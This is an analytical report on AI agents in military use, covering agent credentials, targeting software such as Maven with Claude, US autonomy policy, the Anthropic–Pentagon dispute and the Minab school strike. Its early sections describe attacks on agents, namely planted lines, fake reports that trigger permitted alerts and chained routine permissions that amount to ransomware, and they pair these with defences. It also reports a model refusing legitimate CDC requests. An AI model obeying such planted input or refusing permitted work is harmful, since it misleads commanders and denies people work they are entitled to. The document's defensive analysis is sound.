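CaMeL's plan and labels stay within the agent's own software, so a database at another headquarters can control access only through the credentials it receives. Ordinary web logins work poorly for agents, a problem *AI Identity* (2026) traces to OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one online service use a person's account at another. OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to consent and authority is passed on only once. Without changes to the standard, developers either let the agent reuse the user's token, so the logs don't show the agent's role, or give it a permanent key with broad access.

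An "on-behalf-of" token avoids this. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and an authorisation server issues a new token that lists the user and the agent separately, so the database can check both.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that the user also sign the delegation. An identity provider signs a token identifying the user, and a second token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both, states what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has withdrawn the delegation.

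In the bridge example, the lieutenant's delegation token would apply the intersection rule by including the task's permissions in the credential itself. It might allow one agent to search today's intercepts, fetch the partner's report and message the watch officer until 18:00. The database would verify the signature, the limits and the time. If a planted line led the agent to request the cell's other reports, the database would reject the request because the token does not cover them.

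Someone has to write those limits for every task. A phrase like "sensitive data" is too vague for software to enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's plain words into formal rules, which the user then corrects and approves. They would apply the rules mainly to resources such as folders and databases, because those are easier to list than everything an agent might do.

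*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, adopts the rule that a hand-over to a sub-agent can only narrow authority, and requires services to validate the whole chain of delegation. The lieutenant's agent could let a translation agent read three intercepts for ten minutes but not message anyone. The proposal only recommends time limits, whereas the six cyber agencies want every delegation to expire.

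NIST has not yet settled the basic design of agent identities. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity details should be permanent or last for one task, whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, and how to issue and revoke keys. Tying it to hardware would make a stolen key less useful to an enemy, but it could stop a unit from moving its agents to a spare server after losing the original.

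The formal comment period ended on 2 April 2026. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Galluzzo says a project to demonstrate agent identification is planned. Armed forces that need such credentials now will have to choose among drafts and adapt them later.

### False reports, permitted actions and lost contact

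An enemy can deceive an agent without giving it any instructions. If a fake radio message says that 30 tanks have crossed the bridge, the reading model includes the tanks in its summary, and the interpreter sends the summary to the watch officer, as the lieutenant asked. The claim is correctly labelled as untrusted, but so is everything else in the summary, so the label does not distinguish the false claim from the true ones. Genuine but outdated records, such as old targeting data, can mislead an agent in the same way.

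Labels could help a person judge such a claim if the system displayed them. The watch officer might take the partner's report as confirmation of the crossing when the partner had copied the same intercept. A label listing the original source would show this, if the partner passed that information on.

An attacker can also abuse permitted actions. If the lieutenant adds "and alert the engineers if anything has crossed", the alert becomes part of the trusted plan, and the enemy can trigger it with the fake message. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and multi-CaMeL allows it because the plan has not changed. Kurakin and colleagues point to a related danger in sequences of ordinary steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine for an administrator, but a token that permits all three would also permit a ransomware attack.

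Delegation tokens only partly help units that lose contact and don't learn that a permission has been withdrawn. South and colleagues note that services can verify some credentials without always relying on a central identity provider. A cut-off unit could therefore still check who signed a token and, if its clock is right, whether the token has expired.

The unit could limit the harm from missed withdrawals by keeping the latest list of withdrawn tokens and refusing riskier actions as that list gets older. CaMeL's checks would still work without contact if the unit ran both models and the interpreter on its own machines, but the lists of permitted readers would slowly go out of date.

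## Agents that propose targets, and who may limit them

The US military already uses software that turns intelligence into lists of targets. The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other information on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026.

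Maven started in 2017 as a project to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. Palantir later expanded it, and Anthropic's Claude was added in late 2024. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper on military software from the think tank CSIS, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record in March 2026, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans.

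From these accounts, Maven looks more like a decision-support system than an agent, because officers ask it for a list and then decide what to strike. The newer tool described in Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, may go further, because an agentic tool would plan its own searches instead of answering one query at a time. It is unclear from the phrase "target options" whether the tool also ranks the targets or matches them with weapons. Tucker reported in June that concerns persisted about the power and governance of such software.

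### From data to a strike

Attacking a target involves at least four steps, and the public evidence for what software does varies from step to step.

| Step | What the software does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Maven merges many feeds into one picture | Public description by a named official |
| Ranking targets | Maven with Claude lists targets by type and orders them by importance | Klare's account |
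| Pairing weapons | Maven picks the best-placed unit and suggests munitions and a line of attack | Public description by a named official |
| Authorising the strike | Maven presents the choice, and an officer clicks | Officials' assurances that a person decides |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described Maven at a Palantir conference in March. He was promoting the system to Palantir's customers and gave no error rates. CSIS describes Maven more narrowly than he does, as software built for intelligence and targeting that does not plan missions or keep aircraft out of one another's way.

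Claude's role is less clear. Klare writes that the combined system can review damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign. "Orchestrate" could mean ranking the targets or only summarising reports about them.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The official did not say how often officers reject targets the software proposes. That figure would be more informative than the assurance, since officers who almost never reject a target may be reviewing very good proposals or hardly reviewing them at all.

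### What a commander's approval covers

Suppose a commander asks a targeting agent to find mobile missile launchers that threaten a port. The agent searches four of the twelve sources that cover the area. In a satellite image taken nine hours earlier, it finds a long vehicle under netting. A patrol has reported a farmer's water tanker nearby, but the agent gives this little weight because the patrol was two kilometres away. It offers three options: a cruise missile now, an aircraft in 40 minutes or a drone after dark. The commander picks the aircraft.

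The commander has chosen only a weapon and a time. The agent had already decided that the vehicle was a launcher and that the patrol's report didn't matter, and it had left out the option of waiting for a fresh image. The commander is still responsible for the attack but, like the captain who approved the battery transfer, could judge only what was on the screen.

A better screen would show the age of each source, which matters because outdated data reportedly contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab. It would also list the evidence that the agent rejected and always include the option of not striking. The system should keep a copy of exactly what the officer saw. If the log contains only the word "approved", an investigator cannot tell whether the officer dismissed the tanker report or never received it.

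Stanley praised Maven because officers can go from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system". This puts the software that proposes a strike in the same system as the software that orders one. An agent that proposes targets does not need permission to task a weapon. If the tasking software accepts an order only with the commander's own credential, valid for one target and a short period, an agent that malfunctions or is compromised can propose a bad target but cannot start an attack by itself.

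### Davidovic's argument against targeting agents

Requiring a person to click to approve a target may not be enough, however well the software enforces it. The philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that some agents leave people with too little to judge. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Davidovic starts with what makes agents attractive. Older software needed its goals set in advance, such as sending an alert when something crosses a perimeter. A commander can tell an agent in plain words that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent can then task sensors, compare scraps of evidence such as a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and decide when it has enough to answer. She calls this "initiative". The agent can also interpret conflicting evidence. If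 a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number, the agent can treat the mismatch as a clue instead of averaging the figures.

Davidovic adds that agents break a goal into smaller ones and reorder them as things change, and that they carry memory from one step to the next, such as which sensor worked well in which terrain. All of this saves people the work of deciding what to look for, what the findings mean and when to stop looking, but much of the human judgment used to be in those decisions. A person who comes in afterwards still has formal authority but can no longer affect them. Davidovic concludes that agents which combine data or manage a battle in lethal settings are incompatible with the human judgment and control that international proposals require. She considers a ban, rejects it as unrealistic and looks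 for the next best way to reduce the risk.

One objection is that intelligence staff have always chosen the sources and written the summary for commanders, and nobody thinks this makes a general's approval worthless. But a general can ask an analyst why she ignored the patrol, and the analyst has her own legal duties and a career to lose. An agent can also answer, but its explanation may not match what produced its output. The comparison with staff works better if people regularly check a sample of the agent's interpretations against the original images and reports.

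Davidovic accepts that some uses of agents are compatible with human control. An agent that only fetches images for an analyst to interpret should be among them. The main example in her argument is Lattice, a battle-management system from the company Anduril, but she notes that there is no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its centre. Her argument is therefore mostly about systems she expects armed forces to build.

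### Whether faster analysis leaves more time for judgment

Defenders of these tools can reply that people judge badly when rushed, and that software gives them more time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran campaign, said in March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "cut through the noise", as Klare reports.

Suppose a targeting team has 600 working minutes a day, and each target takes 50 minutes of searching and ten of judgment, so the team can handle ten targets a day. If software cuts the searching to five minutes per target, the team can either spend 55 minutes judging each of ten targets or keep to ten minutes of judgment and handle 40.

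The reply is right about what the software makes possible, but the outcome depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Cooper also wanted decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and Klare writes that US officials value Maven's speed because it lets them hit Iranian forces incessantly and keep them from recovering. This suggests that at least some of the time saved went into more strikes. There can be a sound military reason for this, since a launcher that is not hit today may fire tonight. But if a command uses all the time it saves on extra targets, its officers do not have longer to think.

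Extra time would not fully answer Davidovic's objection either. An officer could spend 55 minutes rereading the agent's summary and never learn about the water tanker. The time helps if the officer can open the original material and has the training to understand it.

### Minutes per target

The published figures allow a rough estimate of review time. US forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, or about 21 an hour. NOTUS mentions 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, which is about 42 targets an hour if each attack was on a separate target. Over the first 38 days, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets, or about 14 an hour.

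If N reviewers are on duty at all times, targets arrive at a rate of r an hour, and one reviewer examines each target, the average time available is:

minutes per target = 60 × N / r

| Reviewers on duty | First 24 hours (42 an hour) | First four days (21 an hour) | First 38 days (14 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 10 | 14 | 29 | 42 |
| 20 | 29 | 58 | 84 |
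| 50 | 72 | 144 | 211 |

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes 20 people on 12-hour shifts. If an intelligence officer and a lawyer must each examine every target, the same pool has half as long for each examination. If one commander must personally approve every strike, the top row applies to that commander, however many others have already checked the target. Commanders can avoid this by delegating approval, but then the quality of review depends on more junior officers.

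These figures do not show how long reviewers actually spent on each target. The number of reviewers in the table is an assumption, and the strike figures count only targets that US forces struck, regardless of when officers first examined them. Planners probably prepared many of the early targets before the war. If officers had already approved 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets, ten reviewers would have had 72 minutes for each of the remaining 200. But reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they had approved nothing in advance and rejected half of the proposals they saw that day, the same ten people would have had about seven minutes for each proposal.

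An average also does not show how much time each target received. Analysts may need two minutes for a radar station they have watched for years and two days for a building in a crowded street. The figures also leave out how many of the targets Maven proposed. The calculation is mainly useful for testing official claims. A command that says its officers review every target carefully could make that claim credible by publishing the number of reviewers and the share of targets they reject.

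### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area that its operator intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

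The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Most such weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden, large-scale attacks.

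Software that only proposes targets may fall outside these rules. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and the Pentagon could treat a program that produces a list of targets as an intelligence tool. (The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover the Army's network-defence agents.) Even if the Pentagon counted the program as part of a weapon, the weapon would probably be semi-autonomous, meaning it engages only targets an operator has selected. The directive expressly allows such weapons to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise those already selected. They still need testing and human judgment but are exempt from the senior review.

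The difficulty is in the word "selected". The directive elsewhere defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. When the commander in the port example accepts the agent's vehicle and chooses an aircraft to attack it, the agent has identified the target and the commander has agreed. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably say that the commander kept control over the decision, as the directive requires. But the same label would then cover both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks to approve a target every three minutes.

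The directive requires the technologies and data sources in a weapon to be transparent to the relevant personnel and open to audit, which helps in tracing failures. A targeting tool outside the directive does not have to meet that requirement unless another rule imposes a similar one.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to close the gap by treating software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS says this would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. On a plain reading, though, the definition excludes an agent that must wait for a commander's approval, because that agent cannot engage anything by itself. The definition would work best for software that already has the technical connection needed to fire and waits only because of a setting that someone could change.

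In a June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains. The Pentagon's deadline was 3 September, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing terms instead of replacing them. "Selected by an operator" would be a good term to tighten first.

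### Ukraine and the international proposals

Ukraine's forces share a battlefield picture through Delta, software that began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map and now takes in drone video, acoustic sensor data and reports from civilians. According to CSIS, a typical strike mission on either side of the war needs three to six people for a single small drone, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

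That spreads decisions among many commanders, each of whom handles few strikes at a time and is often close to the fighting. A central list for a whole campaign can instead leave a few senior officers with hundreds of approvals a day. But a false report in Delta could mislead many Ukrainian commanders at once. The Ukrainian arrangement also results from the technology as much as from principle. CSIS treats the number of people involved as a burden that software should remove, and if Ukraine removes it, the judgment those people add may be lost too.

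The proposals that Davidovic discusses come from United Nations talks on conventional weapons and from REAIM, a series of international meetings on military AI. They call for context-appropriate human judgment and control, while the American directive's central rule mentions only judgment. Control is a stronger requirement because a commander may judge a proposed target sensibly but be unable to influence how the agent searched for it.

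### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers as well as governments try to limit these systems. From 2024, US defence and intelligence agencies used Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, while discussing Claude's addition to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed.

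On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March.

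The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not have a say in military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation.

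Anthropic answered that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

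Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also noted that Michael had written to Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, but she objected to the wider penalties and the reasons for them.

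On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a challenge to the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and considered the designation reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

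The judges also looked at different risks. The evidence before Lin was that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. At the May hearing, Katsas said it made little difference whether the court considered the current model or the one the military would need in three months. Anthropic would train that next model, so its inability to change a deployed one does not resolve his concern. However, the department tests each new model before using it, and Lin found no explanation in the government's record of why those tests would miss a hidden problem.

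On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the law at issue in the Washington case.

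### Limits by contract, training and software access

According to the court order, Anthropic's restrictions on the two prohibited uses were purely contractual, though much of the public argument treated them as if they were built into Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

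| Type of limit | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | The customer breaks the promise and the supplier never finds out |
| Model training | The supplier trains the model to refuse or avoid certain requests | The model refuses a legitimate request or goes along with a harmful one |
| Software access | Software outside the model blocks certain data, tools or users | An administrator sets a permission wrongly, or whoever controls the software cuts off service |

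A contractual limit cannot make a model stop working halfway through an operation. If the department had used Claude Gov in an autonomous weapon and Anthropic had learned of it, the result would have been a legal dispute. The failure that worried Katsas is more likely to come from training, or from access that a supplier controls. In a milder case in 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The court found no sign that Anthropic had intended the refusals, and the company worked with the agency to correct the problem.

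Limits on software access are the most dependable of these, because they do not rely on the customer's honesty or the model's behaviour. In this case, the department and its contractors controlled those limits. Whatever the contract said, they could have either blocked Claude from sending orders to weapons or allowed it to. Trump has since tried, in NSPM-11, to keep suppliers from gaining such control. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that a company may no longer withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns.

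### Supplier limits and public authority

Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for a war in ways that company executives do not. Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse money and a court martial can try an officer. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, one model might plan a strike that another would not, for reasons nobody had voted on. Phoning a company for an exception would be unworkable when a missile is minutes away. CSIS argues that the military should own its main battle-management software, partly to protect it from decisions by chief executives.

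But "any lawful use" protects only as far as the law does, and the executive branch can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model fails. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", and a manufacturer that thinks its product unsafe for some purpose would normally be expected to say so. A company that declines to sell for that purpose does not stop the military from pursuing it, because the department can buy elsewhere.

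That last point also shows that such a refusal gives the public little protection. Klare reports that after the Pentagon barred Anthropic, it recruited OpenAI and others to take over the work. A limit that disappears when the customer changes supplier protects the public less than a rule that covers every model. Suppliers would probably do more good by giving the military and Congress their test results, including the tasks at which their models fail, and leaving public authorities to set limits that apply to everyone. This assumes that those authorities will act on the results, and the missed deadline for the directive gives some reason to doubt that they will.

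Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare would not have settled whether agents may draw up target lists, because a system like Maven falls outside that category when an officer approves each strike. The officer's approval probably also exempts the system from the directive's senior review.

A clause in the Senate's 2026 defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported in June, but the bill does not define those levels. Congress could make the clause enforceable by requiring the military to record what evidence the reviewing officer saw, how long the review took and whether the officer was free to reject the target.

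## The Minab school strike: tracing a failure through people, data and software

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. No public evidence shows that an autonomous agent chose the school as a target. But the US military was already using AI in its targeting process, and nobody outside the official inquiry can tell what part, if any, it played in this strike. The case shows how hard it is to trace a failure when AI may be one part of a process that involves many people and databases.

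Within about ten days, outsiders had worked out who fired the missiles. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump blamed Iran at first, and on 24 June he still said "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). What caused the strike and who bears responsibility for it are much harder to establish, because the military holds most of the evidence.

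### The strike and the death toll

The school's staff had learned that the war had begun and were telephoning parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has gathered accounts from survivors and relatives. A teacher who was in the schoolyard said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the second hit the area where the principal had just moved a group of pupils for safety. Many parents had been given half an hour or less to reach the school.

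Most published death tolls fall between 156 and 182. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, the county prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. American sources have generally given higher numbers. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths in March, and 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports in July of at least 175, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave the highest of these counts, 168 children and 14 adults, as CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

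That last count probably mistakes the old total of 168 for the number of children alone. The Airwars figure is the most reliable because it is based on names, and the prosecutor's figure is almost the same. Early counts were bound to be rough because doctors could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies.

### How the school reportedly became a target

Several groups normally handle information about a fixed site before anyone fires at it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, records what each foreign site is. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, builds its target list from these records. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old information against newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours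 before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

In the table, "reported" means that a claim comes from unnamed officials or from press accounts of the unpublished inquiry.

| Link | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A fence separated the school building from a Revolutionary Guard naval base between 2013 and 2016 | Established by satellite images |
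| Analyst's note | In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school, but used a tool with no link to the target database | Reported |
| Database | Analysts reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry | Reported |
| Target list | The DIA supplied a military label for the building, and Central Command officers created coordinates from the old data | Reported |
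| Warnings | Senior commanders approved targets despite notices that the data was out of date | Reported |
| Final review | Reviewers checked the building in the last two days before the strike | Unknown |
| AI software | Maven or Claude displayed, ranked or recommended the building | Unknown |
| Launch | A Tomahawk hit the base next door | Established by video |
| Impact | A US missile hit the school itself | Reported, and consistent with the public evidence |

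The change to the building is the best-documented part of the failure. By the time of the strike, the watchtowers near the school were gone, and it had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. In March, an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) showed that new walls had separated a medical clinic at the site from the surrounding buildings in 2022. A single database correction in 2019 would therefore have fixed the record for the school but not for the clinic.

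The evidence for the middle of the chain is much weaker. In March, investigators still did not fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA had newer information. In late June, the Los Angeles Times published the account of the 2019 note in a story on the inquiry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises that story and says at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. CNN later reported the bypassed warnings. These accounts are consistent with each other, but nobody can check them against a document, and the people talking to reporters may have reasons to shift blame from one office to another.

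### An inquiry without published findings

The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Michigan Public reported that the inquiry would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. The general submitted a report in April. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Two months later, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

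In a letter of 24 July, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked who else had to sign off on the report and what criteria they were using to judge it. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

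Cohen's sources also say that the military had not completed its battle damage assessment by early July, which left a gap in the evidence. The military normally carries out this assessment in three stages after a notable strike. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the missile hit what its planners intended, and analysts finished those within a week. Nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts go through all the satellite images and other intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Another of Cohen's sources said they could have.

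The official's concern about independence is reasonable, because the DIA reportedly supplied the wrong label and would have been reviewing its own work. But the third stage was not supposed to assign fault, and the general's inquiry could have used its findings as evidence. Another possible reason for the omission is that a third-stage review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's account of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the DIA's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources say senior leaders did not want a repeat.

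Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while it was still striking Iran. That could have done harm beyond the delay, because if one building had an out-of-date label, others on the list may have had the same problem, and the officers choosing the next targets most needed to know. Aviation authorities often issue urgent safety warnings long before they finish an accident report. Central Command could have issued a similar warning internally without publishing anything about blame.

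### Old data, missing checks and haste

The press has offered several explanations for the strike, often as if they were alternatives. They mostly describe different stages of the same failure.

Old intelligence comes first in the chain. Military experts interviewed by Albergotti said Central Command would have taken the site off the target list if the database had identified it as a school. But old pictures may not have been the problem. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the fence and probably the play area, which appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. If the seven-year figure is right, the label was older than the picture, and someone either failed to look at the picture closely or had no way to get the label changed. This also fits the report that an analyst spotted the school in 2019.

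Verification should have caught the mistake, whatever its cause, and the check was not difficult. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation republished by the Business Standard, describes what anyone could have found online. American targeting doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that one former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Maven project in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely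 find people for the work.

The pace of operations may explain why the check didn't happen. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by China's state news agency, describes constant pressure from Pentagon leaders to supply targets quickly. Analysts updated high-priority targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left many lower-priority sites unchecked, including the one in Minab. An image from December 2025 apparently showed people playing in the schoolyard, so current evidence was available to anyone with time to look.

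A hypothetical example shows how this produces errors. Suppose there are 1,000 fixed targets and analysts can recheck 30 a day. After 20 days they have rechecked 600, leaving 400. If one in 200 of those has become a school or a clinic, two sites are still wrongly listed as targets, even though the analysts have worked at full capacity. Adding targets makes the problem worse unless the number of analysts also rises.

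Starting with missile launchers made sense because they were the most direct threat to US forces, but that didn't require keeping the unchecked sites on the first day's list. Buildings don't move, so a planner could leave one until someone has compared two photographs of it. The people and equipment inside can leave, however, and a naval base that survives the first morning may be empty by the second. That is a real military drawback, but for a low-priority site with no recent check, it seems small compared with the risk of hitting civilians, especially as the United States had chosen when the war would start.

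At least for the databases, CNN's sources contradict the remaining explanation, that software passed on the old data without warning. According to a summary of their account, both the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s, and its intended replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), carried notices that users must update information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Two of the sources told Cohen that senior commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency".

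Officers may not have seen the notice in the database if they approved targets in Maven or from a printed list. The notice also seems to have covered Iranian targets in general. An officer who sees the same warning on every entry cannot tell from it which entry is wrong, and will soon stop reading it. A line on the school's own record, such as "last checked against imagery: 2013", would have been much harder to ignore. The reports of warnings therefore weaken the case against the software but do not refute it.

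### What "humans, not AI" leaves out

Many people suspected AI at first. Klare notes that critics blamed overreliance on AI for civilian deaths in the campaign. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans had made the mistake. The officials who spoke to the New York Times also said new technology was an unlikely cause.

This is probably right about the original error. The building's military label was years old, and analysts reportedly had several chances to correct it. Albergotti also explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while a base like the one in Minab would have been on a list that Central Command had kept for decades.

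But the finding is weaker than the headline suggests. The officials said "unlikely" less than two weeks after the strike, when investigators did not yet know how the data had travelled. Descriptions of Claude's role also conflict. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If so, the school could have been one of them, or the software could have moved an old entry up the list. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets.

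Blaming either humans or AI also overlooks ordinary software. People labelled the building as military, but the systems they used allowed the label to remain. The analyst's note was in one tool and the target entry was in another, with no link between them. MIDB relies heavily on people typing in changes, and MARS is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. If the reports are accurate, the people who designed, bought and failed to replace these systems helped to cause the strike, even though none of this involves a language model.

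The problem with the reported warnings was partly one of design, because officers could skip them. The military could have used an enforcement point instead. The software that releases targets for attack would then block any fixed site that had not been checked in, say, the past 90 days, unless a named officer overrode the block and gave a reason. An officer could still go ahead in an emergency, but only for one building at a time, and investigators would have the officer's name and reason within minutes.

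Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more images and public information than analysts can. That depends entirely on what the AI receives. A model that read only the DIA's label would have repeated it, probably in more confident wording, but one that compared recent images with old ones might well have noticed the fence and the sports field. In the invented example above, if such a model flagged 50 of the 1,000 sites as changed, analysts could recheck all 50 in under two days. The model would miss some changed sites, but analysts would be spending their time on the most likely errors.

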